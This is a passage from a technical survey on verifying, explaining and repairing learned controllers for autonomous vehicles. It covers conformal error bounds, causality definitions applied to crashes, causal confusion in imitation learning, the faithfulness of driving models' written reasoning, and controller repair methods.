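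They also tested a guard that examines values inside TaxiNet and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 18% of images fail this check. When one does, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. In the model, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But that figure depends on images failing independently, and if low sun spoils the first image, it will probably spoil the next nine too.

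### Errors that come together

Suppose a perception network misses an obstacle in 1 of 100 frames, and the car brakes in time if the network detects the obstacle in at least one of three frames. The chance that the network misses the obstacle in all three depends on how much the misses depend on one another.

| Relation between misses | Calculation | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
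| Half of all misses lead to another in the next frame | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 400 |
| Fully correlated | 0.01 × 1 × 1 | 1 in 100 |

The network's error rate is 1% in every row, so we can't tell which row applies by testing it on unrelated images. A car travelling at 20 m/s whose camera takes 20 frames a second moves only one metre between frames, so whatever hides the obstacle in one frame, such as fog or glare, will often hide it in the next.

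Assuming independence can also be pessimistic. If the car needed all three frames to be right, independent misses would cause a failure 3% of the time and fully correlated misses only 1%. To find out how correlated the misses are, an engineer has to record consecutive frames. The Markov chain can then include whether the last frame was a miss, as in the second row.

### Bounding the worst error in a run

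*Conformal prediction* can bound perception error without assuming how errors within a run are related. Suppose we record 99 runs, take the largest perception error from each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th number. The errors within a run can be correlated in any way because each run contributes only one number.

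*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bound in reachability analysis. If the bound is 0.8 m, the analysis allows for an error of up to 0.8 m either way in the estimated distance at every step. If the resulting enclosures avoid the unsafe states, a new run is safe with at least 95% probability.

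A single bound for all states can be needlessly loose, for example when a camera blurs images only at high speed. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each. The chances of exceeding the bounds add up, so two regions could have chances of 2% and 3% to keep the total at 5%. On a simulated car that climbs a hill using images and on a small racing car with lidar, the regional bounds gave tighter enclosures than bounds that vary with time.

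The guarantee holds only if new runs use the same controller and have the same mix of starting states and conditions as the recorded runs, so an engineer who retrains the controller has to record new runs. The method is also impractical for very small failure probabilities, because a bound that at most one run in a million exceeds requires 999,999 recorded runs.

Hsieh and colleagues instead start from the safety requirement. For a lane-keeping car, they calculate how large perception errors can be at each position without making the controller unsafe, then measure how often the real network stays within those limits. It did so more than 90% of the time in some conditions but much less often in others. Outside the limits, the proof no longer applies, although the car may still be safe.

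In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider a vehicle that moves to a new environment. They give each error rate a range instead of a single value and calculate the highest probability of failure within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate how likely its error rates are to lie inside the ranges. The guarantee combines two probabilities, as in "there is a 90% chance that this environment is one in which at least 99% of runs are safe". The 90% also depends on what the engineer believed about the new environment before collecting data.

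### Pilots who respond at random

The plant can also behave randomly. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a pilot could respond to advice in three ways, and a very unlikely sequence of responses counted as much as a likely one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each response a probability. After advice to climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at a third of g (the acceleration of gravity) with 50% probability, upwards at half of g with 30%, and downwards at a third of g with 20%. The intruder's vertical acceleration is also random.

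They divide the states into cells and use a network verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give somewhere in each cell. This produces a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain with choices, in which the tool always assumes the worst choice:

P(cell) = max over possible advice of Σᵢ pᵢ × (highest P of any cell that outcome i can reach).

P is an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision, and it is 1 for cells where one has occurred. The tool works backwards in time from those cells. Suppose the pilot has three possible responses to the network's advice, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they lead to cells where P is at most 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10. The bound for that advice is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.033. If the network could give different advice elsewhere in the same starting cell, and the bound for that advice is 0.05, the tool records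 the larger bound, 0.05.

With large cells, these worst-case choices add up quickly. In a simplified version with a fixed descent rate for the intruder, the first bound was 1, which is useless. Splitting the critical cells raised their number from 340,000 to 12 million and lowered the bound to 0.027. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 0.0605 from any permitted state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and below 0.0473 if both are flying level. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The method wouldn't work for a controller that takes images, because an image has far too many input values to divide into cells.

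A 6% bound is too weak to certify an aircraft system, but the assumptions about the pilot are pessimistic. After advice to climb or descend, the pilot has a 20% chance every second of accelerating the wrong way. The model is optimistic about repeated errors, however, because it draws a new response each second. Five wrong responses in a row therefore have a probability of only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, yet a pilot who misheard "climb" as "descend" could easily keep descending for five seconds.

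## Explaining one crash by what surrounded the car

Falsification tools and failed proofs often give an engineer a run that ends in a crash, but the run doesn't show why the controller crashed. According to *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019), these counterexamples can be very long and often include many events unrelated to the violation. For example, a car on an obstacle track may pass a dozen obstacles before it hits one. To find out which obstacles mattered, we have to ask what would have happened without them.

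### The but-for test

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) starts from this test to define causality formally. A is a but-for cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A.

In the wet-road crash from the first section, the car held its speed at 62.1 m because its threshold was 62 m, and then braked too late. Several changes would each have prevented the crash, including these three:

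| Change | Braking begins | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes give 5 m/s², as on a dry road | 42.1 m | 40 m | stops 2.1 m short |
| Start 10 cm nearer | 62.0 m | 50 m | stops 12 m short |
| Threshold of 72 m | 62.1 m | 50 m | stops 12.1 m short |

All three pass the but-for test, so which one we call the cause depends on what we allow to vary. An investigator who takes the weather and the starting point as given is left with only the threshold, while one who takes the controller as given must exclude the threshold but can still cite the rain.

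What is normal is known to affect what people call a cause, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition to take account of this. If the car usually drives on dry roads, most people would blame the rain, and few would blame the ten-centimetre difference in starting position, because starting at 102.1 m is no more unusual than starting at 102.0 m.

An explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows. *Causes and Explanations* treats an explanation as the information that person needs to establish the cause. An engineer who already knows that the road was wet learns nothing from "it was raining", but may learn something from the value of the threshold.

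### Two cases the but-for test gets wrong

In *overdetermination*, two causes are present and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. The forest would still have burned if only one of the two had happened, so neither passes the test.

The same can happen with the car. Suppose its brake pads are so worn that they can't slow it at more than 4 m/s² on any road. It would still have crashed on a dry road with worn pads, or on a wet road with new pads. The test therefore counts neither the rain nor the pads as a cause, although the car would have stopped on a dry road with new pads.

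In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect, but a second would have produced it if the first had not. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though her rock broke it.

Preemption occurs on the wet road if a second obstacle is 5 m behind the first. Without the first obstacle, the car would have measured 67.1 m to the second after two seconds, held its speed, begun braking at 47.1 m and hit it at about 5 m/s. The car would have crashed either way, so the obstacle it actually hit isn't a but-for cause of "a crash".

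### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition handles both cases. It describes a situation by variables, with an equation for how each one depends on the others. In the 2015 version, a set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. If we change these facts, and perhaps hold some other variables at the values they really had, the outcome no longer occurs.
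3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

For the two obstacles, we add a variable for whether the car hits the second one, which it didn't in the real run. If we remove the first obstacle and hold this variable at "no", there is no crash, so the first obstacle is a cause. Removing the second obstacle doesn't prevent the crash, whatever we hold fixed, so it isn't a cause. Holding the variable at "no" is a purely logical step, since in any simulator the car would hit the second obstacle once the first was gone.

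We have to change both the rain and the worn pads to prevent the crash, so the cause is the pair, and each fact is only part of it. Two earlier versions of the definition count each fact as a cause by itself, because they also let us change other facts before testing that one. For example, we could fit new pads and then ask whether the rain matters.

The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. Without a variable for hitting the second obstacle, the definition can't identify the first obstacle as a cause by itself. Halpern accepts that no one can convincingly show that any definition of causality is the right one, and aims to show that this one is useful.

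### Scoring responsibility

A fact is either a cause or it isn't, but some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore introduced a score called the *degree of responsibility*. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the formula

responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one makes the difference. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more could change the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

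On the wet road, each of the three changes in the table prevents the crash on its own, so the weak braking, the starting point and the threshold each have a responsibility of 1. If the brake pads are also worn, the rain and the pads each have a responsibility of 1/2.

When an investigator is unsure of the facts, Chockler and Halpern average the responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the *degree of blame*. If the investigator thinks the pads were equally likely to be worn or not, the rain's degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

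Responsibility scores needn't add up to 1. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, gives shares that do. Baier and colleagues survey its uses in verification. When a crash requires two faults together, each has a responsibility of 1, and when either fault alone is enough, each has 1/2. The Shapley value of each fault is 1/2 in both cases.

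### Marking causes on a counterexample

Chip designers were using these ideas years before anyone applied them to learned controllers. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool in IBM's verification software RuleBase. A counterexample here is a table that shows whether each signal is on or off at each clock tick. The tool puts red dots on the entries that caused the violation.

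Suppose the specification requires signals a, b and c to be on at every tick, but all three are off at the first tick. Switching on just one of them still leaves the specification broken, so no entry passes the but-for test. Once two are on, switching on the third fixes the violation, so all three get a dot. When a run breaks the specification at several moments, the tool marks only the first, because that is usually the one the engineer cares about.

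Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so the tool approximates it in time proportional to the lengths of the run and the formula. The tool sometimes marks an entry that isn't a cause, but Chockler reports that this happens only in contrived examples.

The tool compares the run with the formula without using the system that produced the run. This makes it fast, and it helps when a formula combines many conditions, as the traffic rules in an earlier section do. But if the specification is "the gap is always above zero", the only dot on the wet-road run would mark the gap at the moment of impact, which the engineer already knows about. The engineer has to change the scene and run the closed loop again to learn why the gap reached zero.

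### Obstacles that reproduce the crash

Elimelech and colleagues explain a crash of the lidar car on the obstacle track by looking for a *sufficient explanation*, a set of obstacles that makes the car crash in the same way when all the others are removed. The set must be minimal, meaning that the car would no longer crash in the same way if any obstacle in the set were also removed.

An explanation can include only obstacles that the car's lidar detected before the crash, because the car can't have reacted to the rest. Undetected obstacles can still rule out a candidate explanation, since the car may run into them once other obstacles are removed.

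The crash must also be of the same kind, which Elimelech and colleagues define by the obstacle that the car hit. This avoids the preemption problem. If the outcome is "the car hits the first obstacle" instead of "the car crashes", removing that obstacle prevents the outcome, even if the car then hits the obstacle behind it. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because even a tiny change to the scene can shift the path slightly. The explanation can depend on which crashes someone decides to count as the same.

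The shape of the track never varies, because Elimelech and colleagues argue that a crash on a different track would be a different event. An explanation therefore consists only of obstacles and applies only to that track. If a tight bend left the car no room to recover, the explanation would not include the bend.

The simplest search tries every subset of the detected obstacles, which takes 2ⁿ simulations for n obstacles. A guided search uses responsibility to decide which obstacles to try first:

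1. Remove random sets of obstacles and simulate each result.
2. Whenever the original crash doesn't happen, record the removed set. Discard any set that contains a smaller recorded one.
3. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest recorded set that includes it.
4. Starting from an empty track, add the obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash returns.
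5. Try every subset of these obstacles and keep the smallest that reproduces the crash.

Elimelech and colleagues compared the searches on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the last four columns count simulations. "Samples" are the random removals in step 1.

| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Every subset | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
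|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size every time. With 200 samples and 12 or 15 obstacles, it needed about a third as many simulations as trying every subset. With 6 or 9 obstacles, it needed more, because the sampling alone took more simulations than the full search. Taking too few samples can also increase the number of simulations. With 15 obstacles and 100 samples, the ranking was often poor, so step 4 collected many irrelevant obstacles and step 5 had to try all their subsets.

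With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, leaving out step 5 reduces the number of simulations to 207, but the median explanation then contains 7.5 obstacles instead of 3. All these medians come from only eight crashes each, and all the crashes happened on the same track.

### Obstacles whose removal prevents the crash

An engineer who knows how to reproduce a crash may still not know how to prevent it. In an example from *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car crash into obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 3 wouldn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it.

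A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene stops that crash from happening. Here, obstacles 1 and 3 form one. They can't cause the crash by themselves, but it doesn't happen without at least one of them. (Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but only because the car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there.)

In this simple model, where each obstacle is either present or absent, a necessary explanation is the same as an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. A crash can have several equally valid explanations of either kind, so a tool that returns one hasn't ruled out the others.

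The necessary and sufficient explanations of the wet-road crash differ in number and size. Suppose we can change only the braking, the starting point and the threshold, each to its value in the first table. Changing any one of them prevents the crash, so there are three necessary explanations with one element each. But the crash happens only when the brakes are weak, the car starts at 102.1 m and the threshold is 62 m, so the only sufficient explanation contains all three.

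Yaacov and colleagues tested their guided search for necessary explanations on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles. The crashes came from 12 types of track in LiteRacer, the simulator from the earlier study, and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. For each combination of track and number of obstacles, the guided search needed fewer simulations on average than trying subsets in order of size. The reduction ranged from 5% to 78% and was generally smaller in MetaDrive.

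They then used the explanations to look for a similar scene without the crash, moving only obstacles that belonged to a necessary explanation. They compared this method with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier tool that learns a model of the system from past simulations, giving each method 400 simulations. On the LiteRacer tracks with 19 obstacles, the new method's crash-free scenes differed from the original by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.48 for DeCaF and 0.90 for random changes. Random changes always found a crash-free scene in LiteRacer, so the new method's advantage there was that it changed the scene less. In MetaDrive, the new method also found crash-free scenes more often than the other two.

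These scenes show what would have prevented the crash, but an engineer usually can't rearrange the obstacles on a real road. The controller still has to handle the original scene.

### How far an obstacle would have to move

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and it can make very different obstacles look equally important. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. However, only three of them, obstacles 7, 8 and 9, belong to the sufficient explanation.

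To separate the five, they move obstacles instead of removing them and define responsibility as

1/(1 + d),

where d measures how far the scene has to change, in the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the crash. They estimated the scores from 200 random changes. The last column follows from the formula.

| Obstacle | Responsibility by removal | Responsibility by distance | Distance d |
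|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation now come first.

A sufficient explanation guarantees the crash only when all other obstacles are removed. In this example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash when they are alone on the track. But if we remove only obstacle 0 from the original scene, the car doesn't crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Some of the remaining obstacles must divert the car onto a safer path. An engineer who adds other obstacles to create new test scenes therefore has to simulate each scene to see whether the car still crashes.

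Yaacov and colleagues tested the distance scores on the same two simulators, with 15 types of track, 100 crashes on each and 10 to 14 obstacles. Ranking obstacles by distance consistently found a sufficient explanation in fewer simulations than ranking them by removal.

They also found every sufficient explanation of each crash. Going down the ranked list of obstacles, they recorded what share of the explanations was complete at each point, and summarised how early this happened as a score from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.16 with removal to 0.33 with distance over the LiteRacer tracks, and from 0.25 to 0.37 in MetaDrive. Distance did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles and practically tied in the other.

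A random order would score about 0.25 if each explanation contained three obstacles, so the removal scores may have been a weak baseline, possibly in part because both rankings measure which obstacles are *necessary*, while the search is for a *sufficient* set. Yaacov and colleagues chose to measure necessity because crashes are rare among the random changes, so there is more data on changes that prevent the crash than on changes that reproduce it.

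Distance works well here because every change is a shift in an obstacle's position. It works less well for causes with different units. On the wet road, either moving the start by 0.1 m or raising the braking by about 0.75 m/s² prevents the crash. Using these numbers as distances gives the starting point a responsibility of 0.91 and the braking 0.57, but measuring the start in centimetres lowers its score to 0.09. The first result also ranks the starting point above the rain, whereas most people would rank the rain higher.

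*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) also uses distance, here to judge an event during a run by comparing that run with the most similar runs in which the event doesn't occur. The result again depends on how we measure similarity.

### Crashes near the original one

An engineer can ask how much could change without preventing a crash, rather than what would have prevented it. On the wet road, every start from just over 102 m to just under 110 m leads to a crash if nothing else changes. The start at 102.1 m is at the edge of this range, so ten centimetres made a large difference. But those ten centimetres are a poor explanation of the crash, because nearly all the other nearby starts would have ended in one too.

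When a run has several inputs, varying them one at a time can be misleading about which ones matter. Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. In the failing run, the car exceeds both 120 km/h and 4,500 engine revolutions per minute. Seven numbers describe how far the driver presses the accelerator. When they are varied one at a time, six seem not to matter, because the others still produce the failure. When all seven vary together, four have to stay close to their original values for the failure to persist.

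Diwakaran and colleagues therefore look for a range for every input such that almost any combination within the ranges still fails:

1. Simulate many runs with inputs around those of the failing run.
2. Choose ranges that include the failing run but none of the runs that passed.
3. Simulate 1,300 new runs with inputs drawn at random from these ranges.
4. If every run fails, accept the ranges. If one passes, narrow the ranges and test again with new runs.

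The acceptance test is strict because, by the 3/n rule, 1,300 failures in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.25% of the combinations would pass.

The method was applied to an artificial pancreas, a controller that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. In one failing run, the patient's blood sugar was dangerously high two hours after the controller was switched on. Of the 111 inputs, 107, including all 103 sensor errors, could take any permitted value without preventing the failure. The four that mattered were the times of two meals, the size of the first meal and the patient's ratio of insulin to carbohydrate.

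But the range for the time of the first meal was less than three seconds wide, so these ranges describe only a small group of failures. For another requirement, even small changes to the failing run made the failure disappear. Diwakaran and colleagues note that engineers may treat such a counterexample as unlikely, or as an artefact of the model.

In this study and the three on obstacles, the researchers change the inputs, run the simulator and compare the outcomes without examining the controller's internals, so they can analyse a network even if its supplier won't reveal the weights. But they can't tell from an answer such as "obstacles 7, 8 and 9" how the network turned the lidar readings of those obstacles into the steering commands that led to the crash.

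## Finding the fault inside the controller and repairing it

To fix the car, an engineer needs to know which of the controller's commands were wrong and what in the network produced them, not only that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 caused a crash. We can test a proposed answer by changing the suspected part of the controller and rerunning the same scene. If the car still crashes in the same way, the answer was wrong or incomplete.

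### Causal repair: changing commands until the failure disappears

In the wet-road crash, the car read 102.1, 82.1 and 62.1 m and held its speed each time. Braking at any of these readings would have prevented the crash, so each of the three commands to hold speed is an actual cause. Most engineers would blame the last command, because braking 102 m from an obstacle is needlessly early.

A network can give far too many commands to check by hand. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, automate the search. They tested it on *mountain car*, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Their network had 110 time steps to get the car to the top from a standing start, and it failed. The search has four steps:

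1. Divide the possible positions and speeds into cells, and replace the network with a table that gives one command per cell. Shrink the cells until the table fails as the network did.
2. Fill in the table at random until a version gets the car up the hill.
3. Move the commands back towards the network's own, one step at a time, and keep each change if the car still succeeds.
4. Report the commands that still differ as the cause, and the altered table as the repair.

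This requires a simulator but not the network's weights. If 3,838 random tables in a row fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one table in 1,000 would succeed, which suggests that the fault lies outside the controller. But with 20 possible commands in each of 252 cells, there are 20²⁵² tables, so an enormous number could still succeed even if the fraction is that small.

The repaired table got the car up the hill, but it differed from the network in 153 of the 252 cells. A diagnosis that marks 61% of the cells as faulty isn't very informative. It also can't be minimal, because the repaired run uses one cell per step and lasts at most 110 steps. At least 43 changed cells were therefore never used and could have kept their original commands.

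The repair also covers only one starting state, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The controller may still fail from other starting states, as it did when the engineer raised the braking car's threshold to 62.1 m.

### Causal confusion: copying the brake light

Some faults occur because the network learned to respond to the wrong cue. Engineers often train controllers by *imitation*, in which the network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead.

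Such a network can do well on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, and the expert brakes twice for ten steps each. A network that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only at the four steps where braking starts or stops, so it scores 96%. On the road, it never brakes, because the light never comes on.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on mountain car, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. Both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. But when the networks controlled the system, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

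The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the number of human interventions supports the result, since it also rose, from 1.3 to 2.9.

The remedy in the paper is to train one network that can act whichever of its inputs are ignored, then run it with different subsets of inputs and see which do best. On mountain car and the hopping robot, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Such trials would be unsafe for a car on a public road, but the method can also use an expert's answers about what to do in selected situations.

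Later work found the same problem in other forms. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tackles the *inertia problem*, in which a car that has stopped stays stopped because stationary cars in the training data usually did. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The general alternative is DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly labels the situations the learner gets into, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

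### Saliency maps and internal features

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. For the car with the dashboard light, it might highlight both the light and the pedestrian. One way to check a map is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image rather than what the network learned. Some popular methods for drawing saliency maps fail this check.

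Even a map that passes shows only how the output responds to slight changes in the pixels. An engineer has to cover the light and run the controller to find out whether the car would brake with the light off.

We can make the same kind of change inside a network. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 numbers, then used trial games to find which numbers the player should use. To see what the rejected numbers represented, they replaced them with random values and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit that revealed the previous action changed or became unreadable, so the method had rejected the right information.

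This works best when each number represents a separate feature. When they deliberately mixed the inputs for mountain car, the repaired controllers did worse.

### Extracting a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with something people can read. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The braking car's rule is a tree with one question: is the distance 62 m or less?

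*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduces VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, each round runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, adds them to the training data and fits a new tree. States count for more when a mistake there would be costly. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a),

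where V is the reward that the network expects from s onwards, and Q is the reward if it takes action a first. For example, 62 m from an obstacle, the wrong action can cause a crash, so that state gets a large weight. At 300 m, there is plenty of time to correct a mistake.

VIPER's trees achieved perfect rewards on the tasks tested and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's, which makes them easier to verify. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't follow the large trees VIPER often produces, even though a computer can list the questions that led to any action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size.

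The tree is also a different controller from the network. Even if the two agree in 99% of states, the crash may have come from the other 1%, and the tree would then give the wrong explanation. A proof about the tree applies to the car only if the engineer installs the tree in place of the network.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some recent driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before they output a path. The model may not use this explanation to plan the path, so it may not tell us why the car crashed. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes one such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, in which the module that plans the path receives the explanation along with information from the cameras and the car's recent motion. The module can therefore plan a path without relying on the explanation.

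In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different information removed. In another test, they replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The table gives scores out of 100 for driving in simulation. "Motion data" means the car's own state, recent path and navigation goal.

| Version | Score |
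|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.5 |
| Decision replaced with an incompatible one | 92.2 |
| No motion data | 79.2 |

The model hardly used its reasoning or its cameras. It scored 92.5 without camera input, so the test may be too easy to show whether reasoning helps in harder traffic.

Song and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weight the model gives to each part of its input. In the final layer, 19% of the attention during planning went to the written reasoning. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the reasoning mattered, so attention can mislead in the same way as a saliency map.

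In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four finished models. They measured how much each edit moved the driving path, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and expressed the rest as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing the stated decision had an effect of 14–19% for Alpamayo-1.5. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%, so these two models needed some text to be present but its meaning made little difference.

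They also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The measure may partly explain the second result, because it judges direction by the side on which the path ends. If a car nudges left as stated while following a right-hand bend, its path could still end on the right and count as a mismatch.

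AutoVLA's stated reasoning usually matches its path, but changing the reasoning has little effect on the path, so both probably come from the same inputs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) treat consistency between scene, reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They trained a model with a reward for consistency, which made its reasoning more consistent and its driving more responsive to rare situations. By contrast, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the actions match the reasoning less well.

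### Why a repair needs a new proof

Once an engineer has found the fault, the fix may be obvious. For the braking car on the wet road, the fix is to raise the threshold from 62 to 72 m. The car then starts braking more than 52 m from the obstacle and needs only 50 m to stop, so it never crashes.

If the brakes wear and give only 3.5 m/s² in the wet, the car needs 57 m to stop. Runs in which it starts braking between 52 and 57 m away then end in a crash, at up to 6 m/s. The proof for the 72 m threshold holds only while the brakes give at least 20²/(2 × 52) = 3.85 m/s², so the engineer has to check the proof again whenever the brakes might have fallen below that.

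The repair can also make runs fail that used to succeed. Suppose the car has to stop within 25 m of the obstacle to deliver goods there. On the dry road, the car stopped 2 to 22 m short with the old threshold, which met the requirement. With the new one, it stops 12 to 32 m short, so about a third of dry runs now fail.

With a network, such side effects are harder to predict. Training on more data can change its commands everywhere, and the retrained highway network still had thousands of dangerous regions. Editing the weights directly has the same problem. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) measured it on mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. The repair method divided the starting states into regions, made random changes to the weights and kept those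 that helped. A protected version rejected any change that caused a failure from a sampled start in a region already proved safe.

| | Underwater vehicle, unprotected | Underwater vehicle, protected | Mountain car, unprotected | Mountain car, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions repaired | 730 of 896 | 730 of 896 | 189 of 523 | 123 of 523 |
| Proved regions that lost their proof | 9 of 141 | 0 of 141 | 29 of 366 | 0 of 366 |

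On mountain car, protection reduced the number of regions repaired. "Repaired" here means only that 100 sampled starts in the region all succeeded. After the protected repair, the verifier could produce proofs for only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions. Checking a region took almost four minutes on average, so one full round used about 130 hours of processor time.

An engineer can instead leave the network alone and add a rule that overrides it in certain states. But overriding the last command before a crash may be too late. On the wet road, no command can save the car once it is 42.1 m from the obstacle. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore work backwards from a failed proof. If no command is safe at one step, their tool, ReachECO, tries the step before. For the braking car, the step before is the reading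 of 62.1 m, where braking still works. The tool then changes the command for that cell and recalculates the reachable states from the earliest step that the change affects, since new commands can lead to new states.

ReachECO was tested on cruise control behind a car moving at constant speed. When it was given in advance the states that made a crash unavoidable, it repaired each of five controllers and verified it over unlimited time. This took about two seconds per controller and changed 8% of the controllers' behaviour. Retraining the same controllers until they passed took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Another method added a small patch to a conventional network and changed only 1%, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so the repair was not proven correct.

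In another test, a car controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and completed the proof in 42 seconds. The proof relies on an over-approximation, so some of those cells may never have been dangerous. ReachECO works only on controllers that give one fixed command per cell, and it was tested on systems with few state variables.

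If an obstacle appears after an engineer has proved a controller safe with a barrier certificate, the new proof doesn't always have to start from scratch. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) changes the certificate only near the obstacle and checks the steps that cross between the old and new parts. The method assumes the model of the vehicle is still correct, so it wouldn't help if the brakes had worn.

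## Investigating a crash on a public road

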